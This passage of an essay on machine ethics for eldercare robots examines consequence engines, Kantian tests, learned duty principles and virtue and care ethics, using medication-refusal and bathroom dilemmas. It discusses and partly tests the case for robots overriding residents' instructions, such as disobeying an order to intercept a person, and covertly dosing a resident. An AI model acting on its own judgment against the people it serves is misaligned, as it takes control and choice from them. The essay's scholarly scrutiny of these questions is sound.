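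A robot that runs on a large language model has no such fixed list, so it could take the bath into account if someone mentioned it. But nobody can say in advance exactly when it will override an instruction, and the resident has an interest in knowing. If her carers can tell her that the robot will knock after 15 minutes and come in if she does not answer, she can agree or ask them to make it 30. If they cannot tell her, she cannot count on being alone in the bathroom even if she orders the robot to stay out.

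## Guidance from consequences and duties

The third premise of the argument for letting robots depart from their rules is that ethical theories and empathy would guide them better than the rules alone. Engineers have most often programmed theories that judge an action either by its consequences or by the duties it fulfils and breaks.

### The arithmetic of consequences

Act utilitarianism, the simplest theory about consequences, holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone it affects, counting each person equally. In the version Anderson and Anderson attribute to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, good and bad are pleasure and displeasure, and ethics becomes "moral arithmetic". A machine can't be sure what its actions will lead to, so it has to weight each possible outcome by its probability.

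In the medication dilemma, suppose that missing a dose of a heart drug lowers the resident's wellbeing by 20 units, and missing a vitamin tablet lowers it by 1. A second reminder does 1 unit of harm by irritating her and works half the time. A report to the care worker does 5 units of harm through embarrassment and lost staff time, and works nine times out of ten. The expected loss from each option is the harm the option itself does, plus the chance that she still misses the dose times the harm of missing it.

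| Option | Cost of the option | Chance she misses the dose | Expected loss, heart drug | Expected loss, vitamin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept her choice | 0 | 100% | 20 | 1 |
| Remind her again | 1 | 50% | 11 | 1.5 |
| Report to the care worker | 5 | 10% | 7 | 5.1 |

The robot should report the heart drug and ignore the vitamin, which seems right. But if the resident hates being reported so much that it does her 15 units of harm, the expected loss from reporting the heart drug rises to 17, and the robot should remind her again instead. The choice depends on an estimate of her distress that nobody knows how to make precisely. The utilitarian robot in the bathroom dilemma waited far too long for a similar reason, because its designers had picked scores that almost cancelled out.

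Her refusal also matters in this calculation only because overriding it would upset her or make her life worse in some other way. If the robot could report her without her finding out, most of that harm would disappear, but many people would think the secrecy made reporting her worse.

### Robots that predict before they act

Consequences attract engineers because a machine can estimate them. The roboticist Alan Winfield makes this point in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, and adds that it is much harder to think how one would build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot called an e-puck a "consequence engine", which is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside its ordinary controls. It works in four steps:

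1. Generate the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each one to predict where the robot and any people nearby will end up.
3. Score the danger to each of them, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
4. Choose an action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose one that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, choose the one that is least dangerous for the human.

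In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) describe a robot near a person who is walking towards a hole, and score how dangerous each outcome is. If the robot stands still or turns left, it stays safe (0) and the person falls (10). If it drives straight ahead, both fall (10 each). If it turns right, it bumps into the person before she reaches the hole (4 each). The robot normally avoids collisions, but it turns right because that is the least dangerous option for her. Dennis et al. describe the collision as "against the rules" but more ethical than letting her fall. This is a very simple case of rule bending, because the designers foresaw the exception and wrote it in.

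In the experiments, another e-puck played the human. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, which existed only in software. The rescuing robot's engine ran on a laptop and, twice a second, simulated about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds ahead. When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it in every run.

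Winfield and colleagues then sent two "humans" towards the hole at the same time, from equal distances. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in roughly two runs out of five. In some of the failures, it tried to reach both and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014) posted one such run on his blog and remarked on its "really great dithering". The successes depended on luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment. The engine therefore sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other, and the robot set off towards it.

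Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the idea with two NAO robots, which are small humanoids. One played the human and could give the other spoken orders. The rescuer guessed where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze, and considered at most five destinations for itself: the two marked locations in the arena and three points along the other robot's path. For each, it predicted how far the "human" would end up from the dangerous location and turned that distance, d metres, into a safety score:

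S = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

A "human" that stops half a metre from the danger scores 0.92, and one that reaches it scores 0.08. If the score is above 0.75 (about 36 centimetres from the danger), the rescuing robot judges an action by its own safety and by whether it obeys its orders, and gives obedience more weight. At 0.75 or below, it considers only the safety of the "human".

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, each with five trials. The robot avoided danger when it had no orders, and walked into danger when ordered to. When the "human" headed for the dangerous location, the robot blocked its path, although this brought the robot close to the danger. In the last experiment, the "human" ordered the robot to go to the safe location and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot disobeyed the order until it had stopped the "human", and then carried it out.

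The last experiment physically demonstrates the behaviour being argued for, in which a robot sets aside an instruction in order to protect the person who gave it. But the conditions favoured the rescuing robot. It could walk at 8 centimetres a second and the "human" at only 3, and the "human" went in a straight line and stopped whenever another robot came within half a metre, whereas a resident on her way to the stairs might walk round it.

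*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that the humanoid robot also wavered when two "humans" were in danger, starting towards one and then switching to the other in three of five trials. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive". The robot recalculated about once a second and had no rule for whom to save first.

The robot's decision procedure is to blame for this, not utilitarianism. If two rescues are equally good, utilitarianism counts either as right and both as better than saving nobody. The robot would have done better to toss a coin and stick with the result. Instead, it compared the options afresh each time and gave no weight to having already set off. The same procedure would be just as unhelpful if two residents rang their bells from opposite ends of a corridor.

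In some experiments, the robot called out "danger!" to the other robot. If the other robot answered that it had understood, the first stopped treating it as unaware of the risk and let it go on. This respects autonomy only crudely, but it is better than anything the robots in the bathroom dilemma could do. It suggests that a robot built to predict consequences can also ask a person whether she knows about them.

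### Whose harm counts for how much

Winfield's robots are not strictly utilitarian, because they put human safety first instead of adding everything together. Vanderelst and Winfield took this ranking from Asimov's laws only for demonstration. They say that the way a robot combines its predictions into one score determines which ethical rules it follows. They chose the numbers in the safety formula arbitrarily, but report that other values gave similar results. A simulator can predict that a resident will be angry and healthy, or content and slightly less healthy, but someone has to decide which is better.

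The scores matter even more when several people are involved. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine so that it adds up the harm to all the humans and picks the action with the lowest total. Suppose the robot can reach someone who is about to fall only by knocking into three other people. At 4 points for a collision and 10 for a fall, three collisions come to 12, so the robot would let the person fall. Raising the score for a fall to 100 fixes this case, but the robot would still let the person fall if it had to knock into 26 people.

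Many utilitarians would accept that enough small harms can outweigh a large one, and would say that 4 was too high for a bump. Cases where the numbers seem right are harder. If a resident with dementia calls out every night and keeps twelve others awake, moving her to a distant room where she is frightened might well increase the total wellbeing of the home. Anderson and Anderson object to utilitarianism because it can sacrifice an individual to the majority in this way. Utilitarianism also has trouble with fairness. They imagine a robot that gives the television remote to one resident because the other watched her favourite programme the day before. A robot that only added up pleasure might give the remote every morning to whoever enjoyed television most.

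A utilitarian can reply that unfair treatment may also have bad effects, such as resentment and other people's fear of being treated the same way, but the robot would have to predict those effects over months. Winfield's e-puck robot had to predict only 10 seconds ahead, mostly movement in a straight line. In the medication dilemma, the robot would have to predict how several missed doses will affect a particular resident's heart, and whether a resident who feels watched will still trust it next week.

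### Testing a maxim

Immanuel Kant judged actions by the principle on which a person acts instead of by their results. He called such a principle a maxim, which has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Under his universal-law test, an action is permissible only if the agent can will, without contradiction, that everyone should act on the same maxim. Whether the agent would like such a world does not affect the result of the test.

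In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turns this into a three-step procedure. His example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan by promising to repay it, though she doesn't intend to.

1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone to get it.
2. She also wills to act on her own maxim in that world.
3. She checks whether the two contradict each other.

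The first step in Olson's logic turns the maxim into the general law ∀x (Wills(x, money for x) → ∃y Does(x, false promise to y)). The proof also needs some ordinary facts. Someone else wants travel money, a promise to repay produces money only if the other person believes it, and nobody believes such promises in a world where people break them. So Karli's promise would not get her the money. But when she acts on her maxim, she assumes that the promise will get her the money. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

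Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant had in mind. Olson uses the "practical" interpretation, on which an action fails the test if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. This rules out Karli murdering a rival for a job, because Karli would not live to keep the job if everyone did the same. The same physical act can pass or fail depending on its purpose. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes, since cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it. The test therefore permits surgery without anyone having to add an exception to a rule against causing harm.

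Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a machine could apply this test. It could deduce directly from facts which actions are allowed and check them for consistency. It could use commonsense reasoning that allows exceptions, so that a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Or it could check whether a new maxim coheres with what it already accepts, much as people revise their beliefs. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, he suggested adding other maxims and supporting rules, and warned that a consistency test alone might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. As Lindner and Bentzen note in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Powers did not work out the details or write a program.

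Olson's version is detailed enough to check, but it assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones. Real people do make false promises, so, taken literally, this assumption implies that nobody would believe any promise to repay. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional failures and wants to add words like "few" and "most" to the logic. Until then, his proof reaches the right verdict partly because it relies on a false assumption about trust.

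When a resident refuses a pill, the maxim "I will remind residents again in order to protect their health" easily passes the test, since reminders would still work if everyone gave them. Accepting the refusal in order to respect the resident's choice also passes. Reporting it probably passes too, unless residents who knew that every missed pill led to a report would start flushing their pills. The test permits at least two of the three options, and perhaps all of them, so the robot can't use it to choose between them.

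The test is more useful against deception. Suppose the robot considers hiding the pill in the resident's yoghurt so that she takes it without knowing. If every carer did this, residents would inspect their yoghurt or stop eating it, and the trick would no longer work, so the maxim fails the test. But the robot could describe the same act as "serving a nutritious breakfast that improves her health", and that maxim would pass.

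Olson admits that his logic assumes someone has already described the action properly, and that it may classify Karli's murder of Jan as permissible if the murder is described as "destroys a collection of cells". He cites the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill for the view that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. If so, the test cannot replace judgement in situations where rules fail, because the robot needs judgement to set up the test.

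Adding circumstances to the maxim doesn't settle the matter. Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal, and requires that the circumstances not already contain the act and the goal. Olson leaves circumstances out because an agent could tailor them to get the verdict it wants. A robot allowed to specify "when a resident on the second floor misses her pill on a Tuesday" could universalize almost any act. But a robot that can't mention circumstances can't distinguish a confused resident from one who has decided against the drug after careful thought.

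Some duties derived from the test are also too loose to guide a robot. Olson proves in his logic that one may not choose never to help anyone for the sake of leisure, since everyone needs help at some time to stay alive. This gives a duty to help some people sometimes, but a robot could not use it to decide whether to stay with a crying resident or take the man next door his medicine.

The test suits robots better than people in one respect. Karli has to imagine a world in which everyone acts as she does, whereas a manufacturer who puts a maxim into ten thousand identical robots comes close to creating one. Residents would learn to check their yoghurt. Asking what would happen if every copy did the same is good engineering practice, even for someone with no interest in Kant.

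### Duties with numbers

Anderson and Anderson start from several prima facie duties instead of one supreme principle. Because it is difficult to know when one duty overrides another, they propose learning this from cases in which people have already judged which decision is right.

Their early program MedEthEx advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind. It gave each option a whole-number score for autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Each case was then represented by the three differences between the options' scores, along with a verdict from ethicists.

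The learning program then looks for conditions that fit all the verdicts. It can begin with the broadest principle, such as "always try again", and add conditions until the principle no longer recommends trying again where the ethicists would accept the refusal. If the conditions now exclude some cases in which trying again was right, the program adds an alternative set of conditions to cover them. The result is a short, readable principle that the robot can cite when someone asks why it acted. This is an advantage over a system that only compares new cases with old ones.

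MedEthEx learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The Andersons later used the same method for a robot that reminds patients to take medicine. Its principle is to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This principle omits the condition about autonomy, so it also applies to patients who decide freely. The Andersons assume that the robot's patient is a competent adult, but a competent adult can still decide out of fear or on bad information.

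A worked case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a resident understands her condition and refuses a blood pressure pill because it makes her dizzy. Missing it will do her some harm. On the Andersons' scale, one might score her case like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | −1 | +2 | −3 |
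| Total | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Accepting her refusal scores one point more in total than challenging it. MedEthEx's principle also favours accepting, because her decision is fully autonomous. The robot's principle requires challenging her, because accepting would fail to prevent harm, and no amount of autonomy can outweigh that. If she were refusing a vitamin tablet, non-maleficence would score 0 for both options and accepting would violate beneficence only mildly, so both principles would favour accepting.

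The robot's principle is easier to defend if "challenge" means only another reminder, as it often does here. Its duties also change over time. An overseer, typically a doctor, tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm or loss of benefit missing it could cause, and how long each would take to occur. If the harm grows steadily to a maximum of 2 after eight hours, it reaches 1 after four. The robot reminds the patient once its principle favours a reminder, and emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

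For the medication dilemma, this approach is better than a rule to report every missed pill. The robot can give a resident hours to change her mind about one medicine and much less time about another. Anderson and Anderson programmed it into a NAO robot that could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to her and email the overseer. But the doctor has to supply the most important judgements in advance. If the doctor enters a high harm for every drug, perhaps to avoid blame, the robot will nag every patient.

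GenEth, a later program, generalises the method. An ethicist describes cases to it in a dialogue, and it infers which duties matter and what principle fits the ethicist's answers. It prompts the ethicist for more information when the answers conflict. The Andersons tested its principles by putting 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers (88%). That is encouraging for a set of short principles, though someone had already picked out the relevant facts for the written questions.

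The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz also built an eldercare robot that uses such a principle to choose among all its activities, first in simulation and then on a NAO. The Andersons had sketched the idea earlier by describing a day in the life of an imagined robot called EthEl. It leaves its charging corner when its duty to do good outweighs its duty to maintain itself. It then offers residents drinks until one of them, in distress, asks for a nurse, and preventing harm takes priority. At ten o'clock a medicine is due. Because the robot keeps comparing its duties, nobody has to write a timetable that covers every combination of these events. That is a good reason to prefer a principle to a long list of rules, even in a home where nothing dramatic happens.

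### Where ethicists disagree

All these systems take the judgements of ethicists as their standard. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that intuitions conflict. They try instead to derive principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons be coherent, which brings them closer to Kant, and claim this also gives a better account of when to respect autonomy. The Andersons deal with conflicting intuitions by limiting what the machine may do. They think most ethicists would agree about most situations in a robot's narrow area of work, and that where ethicists disagree, machines "should not be allowed to make autonomous decisions at all".

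This restriction is sensible, but it removes much of the excitement from the case for going beyond rules. If ethicists agree about a situation that the designers foresaw, the designers can write the answer as a rule. If ethicists disagree, the robot has to leave the decision to someone else. A learned principle could therefore help only in situations that nobody foresaw but that ethicists would find easy if someone described them. Such situations may be common in a care home, where unexpected events more often involve something minor, such as a spilled drink, than a tragic choice.

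The restriction helps less when nobody can take over in time, as in the bathroom dilemma. After a missed pill, by contrast, the Andersons' robot usually has time to email the overseer.

The robot must also recognise when a case is disputed. The duty scores don't show this, and a principle learned from easy cases will produce an answer for a hard one too. The robot would give the resident whose blood pressure pill makes her dizzy another reminder under one of the Andersons' principles and leave her alone under the other. That disagreement is a good reason to let the nurse talk to her.

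## Guidance from virtue ethics and care ethics

Before a duty-based robot can apply its principle, someone must decide which facts of a case matter. Before a Kantian robot can apply its own, someone must describe the action it is considering. Virtue ethics and care ethics begin with these earlier steps. Virtue ethics is concerned with what a person of good character would notice and do in a particular situation, and care ethics with what a particular person needs and how she responds to the help she gets. Because neither theory starts from a general principle, their defenders think they suit robots that will sometimes face situations their rules don't cover.

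### Character, habit and the mean

Virtue ethicists judge people's characters before their individual actions. A character consists of settled dispositions to act in certain ways, and the good ones, such as patience and honesty, are virtues. Aristotle, the most influential virtue ethicist in the West, thought that people acquire virtues through habituation. A new carer becomes patient by behaving patiently day after day, often by copying a colleague who is already patient. To be virtuous, she must also choose the patient action deliberately and for the right reason, so a carer who speaks gently to residents only when the manager is listening does not yet have the virtue.

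Aristotle also held that each virtue is a mean between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency. A carer who never mentions a missed pill again is neglectful, and one who brings it up every five minutes is a nag. The mean need not lie halfway between them. In Aristotle's example, a trainer knows that ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, but that does not make six right, since it is too little for a champion wrestler and too much for a beginner. Similarly, one more reminder may be plenty for a vitamin tablet but not nearly enough for insulin. Finding the mean takes practical wisdom (phronesis), the ability to see what matters in a situation and to choose well.

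Ramanayake and Nallur think this suits robots because people's ethical expectations vary from place to place, even within one region. A robot with a suitable character could adapt to a new care home without a new set of rules.

### Whether a machine could have practical wisdom

Virtue ethics is flexible because it relies on judgement, which also makes it hard to program. Suppose designers gave a robot the rule "Be patient with residents who refuse their medicine." The robot would still have to work out when patience turns into neglect, and it would need judgement to apply any second rule about that too. Groff and Symons (2023) chose Aristotle's standard for asking whether an AI could be moral partly because his idea of full virtue can't be straightforwardly treated as an algorithm, which makes it useful for finding the limits of artificial wisdom. Bringsjord describes phronesis as holistic,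 affective, balanced and creative, and points out that engineers need something more formal.

One reply is that people don't learn wisdom from a code either. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that practical wisdom comes only from experience, so machines would have to get it through machine learning. This follows Aristotle, but it brings back the problem of the robot that learns from brusque carers. Ramanayake and Nallur have the more practical worry that a neural network trained on care workers' behaviour may not act consistently even in the situations it was trained on, and that success in the laboratory does not guarantee success in a care home.

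The philosopher John Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, thinks that robots will fail in people's daily lives unless designers solve the problem of artificial phronesis, or practical wisdom. He describes phronesis as a skill for quickly separating the few right actions from the many wrong ones. It does not work by deductions of the form "in situation x, always do y", because every real situation of consequence happens only once, and past experience never fully settles what to do in it. A robot can rely only on its programming and its learning. If phronesis is a real ability that neither can provide, robots can never have meaningful relations with people.

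The trouble with this argument is that people also rely mostly on past experience. A nurse draws on her training and her years on the ward, even when a resident's situation is new to her. If she can apply what she has learned to a new case, we need a reason to think that a machine can't. Sullins leaves the question open, but he points to John Dewey's attempt to ground phronesis in nature, which might allow agents other than humans to have it.

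In a later talk, *Artificial Phronēsis*, Sullins (2020) defines the goal more exactly: artificial phronesis would be a functional equivalent of practical wisdom in a system that interacts ethically with people, even in novel situations that need creative solutions. He claims that machines would need it to be moral agents on a par with humans, but not that they will ever have it. He expects real systems to fall far short for the foreseeable future and warns that a machine may seem ethical without being so.

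Vallor is more pessimistic in *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*. She says that artificial agents have none of the abilities that phronesis brings together, including moral perception, fitting emotion and imagination. The closest approximation she could find in 2016 was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go with something like creativity but understands nothing outside the game. That comparison now looks dated, since language models can discuss why a resident might refuse a pill, though people still dispute whether the models understand what they discuss. Vallor nevertheless thinks artificial phronesis is useful as an ideal, because it gives critics a standard for challenging designs that are too rigid.

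In *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, Gerdes allows that a robot might eventually behave as if it had a wise person's awareness of a situation, but denies that this would make it an ethical agent. That distinction may not matter to the resident with the missed pill, because she needs a good decision about her medicine, and a reliable imitation of wisdom would be enough for that.

Sullins (2023) has since proposed, more modestly, that users in elderly care be able to follow a robot's inner dialogue as it reasons through a dilemma. This could help even if the robot reasons badly. A nurse who hears that the robot is about to log a third missed dose knows there is a decision to make and can make it herself.

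### A medication robot with four characters

Ramanayake and Nallur borrowed two ideas from virtue ethics for their simulated medication robot, character and learning from good examples. These are simpler than practical wisdom, which they did not try to build. The robot has the two rules described earlier (obey the resident, and report a missed pill that she has acknowledged) and the same kind of ethical layer and case store as the robot in the bathroom dilemma. A practitioner with over ten years' experience in care facilities supplied the expert opinions. The robot's character has three settings, for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and willingness to take risks.

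Each setting becomes a threshold. Suppose an action breaks a rule, but the stored cases support it for the sake of her autonomy. If the robot's settings for autonomy and wellbeing are A and W, the action must pass two tests:

- its autonomy score must be at least (10 − A) / 10
- its wellbeing score must be at least (W − 10) / 10.

Logging a missed dose instead of reporting it scores 0.5 for autonomy. With an autonomy setting of 8, the robot needs only 0.2, so logging passes. With a setting of 3, it needs 0.7, so logging fails. (One copy of the paper has the setting minus 10 as the denominator in the first test. The threshold would then be −1 whatever the setting, and no action could fail. The paper's explanation, that a higher setting lowers the threshold, implies a denominator of 10.)

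The result of the wellbeing test depends on the medicine's impact. By the paper's formula, logging a first missed dose of a low-impact medicine scores about −0.5. A robot with a wellbeing setting of 3 could log the dose because it accepts scores down to −0.7, but one with a setting of 7 could not, because its limit is −0.3. For a high-impact medicine, logging scores about −0.95 and fails at every setting from 1 to 10. The risk setting adds a third test, with a limit that rises from 0.06 at a setting of 2 to 0.77 at 9.

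Ramanayake and Nallur gave the robot four characters and ran each through six cases, which differed in the impact of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. In every run, the resident snoozed and acknowledged the reminders but never took the medicine. Two ethicists then rated what each robot did, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The table covers two of the cases, both with no earlier missed doses. The paper gives a painkiller as an example of a low-impact medicine and insulin as an example of a high-impact one.

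| Character | Low-impact medicine | Ratings | High-impact medicine | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, very low risk | Keeps reminding her | 3, 3 | Alerts a care worker at once | 4, 4 |
| High autonomy, high risk | Reminds her again, then logs the missed dose | 4, 5 | Alerts a care worker at once | 5, 4 |
| Moderate on all three | Reminds her again, then logs the missed dose | 4, 4 | Alerts a care worker at once | 5, 5 |
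| High wellbeing, high risk | Reminds her again, then alerts a care worker | 4, 3 | Alerts a care worker at once | 5, 5 |

With the high-impact medicine, the robot's character makes no difference, because the stored cases match the rule about reporting. Reassuringly, a robot tuned to respect autonomy doesn't let a resident go without insulin. Ramanayake and Nallur say this is because the experts disagreed with any departure from the rule, but the opinions all came from one practitioner. If that person had misjudged a drug, all four robots could have made the same mistake.

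The cautious robot does worst with the painkiller. It refuses to log the missed dose because the risk is too high for its character, and keeps reminding her instead. She still skips the dose, so the robot has pestered her without preventing the outcome it was trying to avoid. Ramanayake and Nallur call this behaviour predictable, though not ideal.

Of the 48 ratings, 37 were 4 or 5 and only one was below 3. However, the ethicists had to take into account the robot's character, its rules and the stored expert opinion, so they were partly rating whether each robot behaved as its designers intended. That probably matters less to a resident who keeps missing doses. All four robots did the same thing about the insulin, but their ratings differed. In another case, a resident who had already missed two doses of a medium-impact medicine, such as a blood pressure drug, missed a third, and all the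 robots alerted a care worker at once. The second ethicist gave the two high-autonomy robots only 3, explaining that robots with such extreme characters should have overridden the expert. The first ethicist gave both of them 5.

### Whether settings amount to character

The robot's settings have some features of a character, since they stay the same from one situation to the next and make its behaviour easier to predict. Ramanayake and Nallur cite Gamez and colleagues, who found that people readily attribute virtues to artificial agents, though less strongly than to humans.

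But the moderate robot received the only rating of 2, which shows how far a setting is from a virtue. In that case, the resident had already missed two doses of a low-impact medicine. The stored cases favoured logging the third missed dose, but the robot rejected this because it would lower her wellbeing too much. It also rejected calling a care worker because that would take away too much of her autonomy, so it just kept reminding her. The robot was set halfway between respecting her choice and protecting her health and did neither, which is the mistake that Aristotle's trainer avoids.

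Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge a related problem. Each setting is a point on a single line, so a robot that is strict about low-impact medicines will be at least as strict about medium-impact ones. No combination of settings will make it report a missed painkiller at once but only log a missed blood pressure pill, even though a resident might want this if she is in severe pain and her blood pressure is only slightly raised. They say a different model of character could solve this, and that the robot is a deliberately simplified demonstration. A real one would need more precise rules, accurate scores, well-researched models of character and regular updates to its cases.

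A person's character also affects what she notices, and it develops through her own practice. The robot detects the same few facts whatever its settings, and a manager can change those settings overnight. If a nurse respected residents' refusals on Monday but overrode them on Tuesday because someone had changed a number, we would say she was following orders. The robot's settings are closer to a care home's policy than to a character. They can still be useful, since a home needs policies and these settings are easy to adjust.

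### Attention, needs and relationships

Care ethics began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice*. She was responding to Lawrence Kohlberg, whose scale of moral development put universal, rational principles at the top. Gilligan argued that women tended to discuss moral dilemmas more in terms of empathy and compassion, and that this approach was different but not inferior. Later writers developed care ethics into an ethics for everyone. It holds that people depend on each other and that care should be judged by how well it meets the needs of a particular person within a relationship.

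Joan Tronto gave care ethics four elements that robot designers often use. Attentiveness means recognising that someone needs something. Responsibility means taking on the task of meeting that need, and competence means meeting it well. Responsiveness means being guided by how the person receiving the care reacts.

In the medication dilemma, an attentive carer would want to know why the resident isn't taking her pill. If it makes her dizzy, a responsible carer would address the dizziness instead of counting missed doses, and a competent one would know whom to ask about a different drug. The carer would also watch how the resident responded to the suggestion. None of this can happen in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, where the robot cannot ask the resident whether she feels dizzy and she can only snooze or acknowledge a reminder.

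Chan (2020), in *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots*, argues that care ethics should be the central framework for designing care robots because it offers principles concrete enough for caring work, fits with the other main ethical theories and the principles of medical ethics, and is closely connected to trust. His concrete recommendations include having robots announce themselves when they enter a private space and keeping cameras off during intimate procedures. He would allow a robot to deceive a vulnerable person only if its developer means well by her, the deception actually benefits her, no workable alternative exists, and it infringes her autonomy no more than other means would. Hiding a pill in a resident's yoghurt would fail this test if nobody had asked her why she was refusing the pill.

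Chan's framework helps less when a patient's needs conflict. He recognises that respecting a patient's autonomy can clash with her other needs when she refuses medicine. But his example of a robot that handles this is the Andersons' NAO, which weighs duties against each other and doesn't depend on care ethics. He also wants robots only to assist under a nurse's supervision, so the nurse would make most of the hard decisions anyway.

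*Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* objects that care ethics was meant as a starting point for theorising, not a finished theory for designers to apply. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects care ethics to produce verdicts, but a perspective can still improve a design. For example, a team that took attentiveness seriously would probably have given the simulated resident a button for "it makes me feel ill".

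Another objection is that a robot cannot take part in a caring relationship. According to *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, responsiveness becomes a simulation when one participant cannot be affected in return. A robot can fulfil part of what Tronto asks for, since it can detect a resident pulling away and slow down. But it cannot be hurt by her anger or cheered by her thanks. If care requires being affected in this way, robots can help with care but not provide it.

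### Adding principles to care

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, accept that robots cannot sympathise with anyone and propose a hybrid of principles and learning to work around this. Two principles, autonomy and vulnerability, would guide the robot from the start. It would also adjust its behaviour according to whether people approve or disapprove of it, which the paper calls "synthetic sensitivity". The robot needs programmed principles, they say, because it cannot have a character.

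The two principles offer direction rather than commands. Pirni and colleagues compare them to Kant's ideas of pure reason, which guide thinking even though nobody can experience or fully reach them. They also see the two principles as complementary. A resident who depends on others can still make her own decisions, and often needs help to do so. For the resident whose pill makes her dizzy, the robot could respect both principles by offering to tell the nurse and doing so only if the resident agrees.

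If she keeps refusing the pill, however, autonomy and vulnerability conflict again, and a principle that only orients does not settle what the robot should do. Learning from approval could make matters worse. A resident who dislikes reminders would show her disapproval, and the robot would learn to stop reminding her, whether or not she understood what the medicine was for. If it learned from her daughter's approval instead, it might learn to nag. Pirni and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and leave the engineering to later work, so nobody yet knows how such a robot would behave.

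### Assessing the whole activity of care

Chan, like Pirni and colleagues, draws on the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe. Her paper *Service robots, care ethics, and design* recommends Care Centered Value Sensitive Design, a method for building the values of care into a robot from the beginning. As Chan describes it, the designer considers the setting, the task, the people involved, the type of robot and how Tronto's four elements show up in that task. In van Wynsberghe's view, designers should not ask whether a robot is ethical in isolation. The same robot could therefore be acceptable for one task in a nursing home and not for another.

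Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, distinguish goal-directed activities, which are done for a result outside the activity, from practice-oriented ones, which are done largely for their own sake. Driving to work is mainly a way to get there, whereas having a drink with friends is about more than quenching thirst. Many activities are both, such as lifting a patient out of bed. The goal is to move her safely into a wheelchair, at a certain angle and speed, but she is also vulnerable during the lift and learns whether she can trust her carer. That trust matters later, when the carer needs her to be honest about her symptoms and take her medicine.

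They conclude that a robot may take on the goal-directed part of an activity if people keep the practice-oriented part. In the medication dilemma, a robot could bring the right pill at the right time and detect whether the resident has taken it. If she hasn't, a person would talk to her about why. This is a sensible division of labour, but it requires someone to be there for that conversation. It also has a drawback if the carer who used to bring the pill no longer comes, because the carer may have found out about the resident's dizziness through small talk on those visits.

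Other papers also consider more than the robot itself. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) uses Tronto's elements of care and van Wynsberghe's method to review how interactions with robots achieve or undermine caring values. *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López, 2025) argues that the question is whether people can trust a team of humans and robots.

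### When good carers differ

Suppose two good nurses disagree about the resident with dizziness. One would wait for the doctor's visit on Thursday, and the other would ring the doctor tonight. Virtue ethics recommends doing what a practically wise person would do, but both nurses may be practically wise, so this advice may not settle which of them to follow.

Ramanayake and Nallur's robot would decide by a weighted vote of its three closest stored cases. If each nurse had given her opinion on a case almost identical to this one, the two votes would cancel out, and a third, less similar case would determine the result. If one nurse had supplied many more cases than the other, her opinion would usually win. Neither result gives us reason to think the winning opinion is right.

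The settings are a better way to handle some disagreements. With the low-impact medicine, the ethicists gave similar ratings to the robot that logged the missed dose (4 and 4) and the one that alerted a care worker (4 and 3). If both are acceptable, someone can choose between them. Ramanayake and Nallur imagine the care home making this choice, but the resident has a stronger claim, since it is her medicine and her privacy.

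Care ethics favours asking the people involved. Tronto holds that those who receive care should be able to say what they need and choose how others meet it, and Pirni and colleagues argue that nobody outside a situation has a privileged view of it. But the people involved may want different things. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) compares the views of residents, caregivers and therapists, and only the caregivers and therapists mentioned efficiency as part of good care. A resident might find a robot rude for hurrying her through her medicines, even if the staff think it competent.

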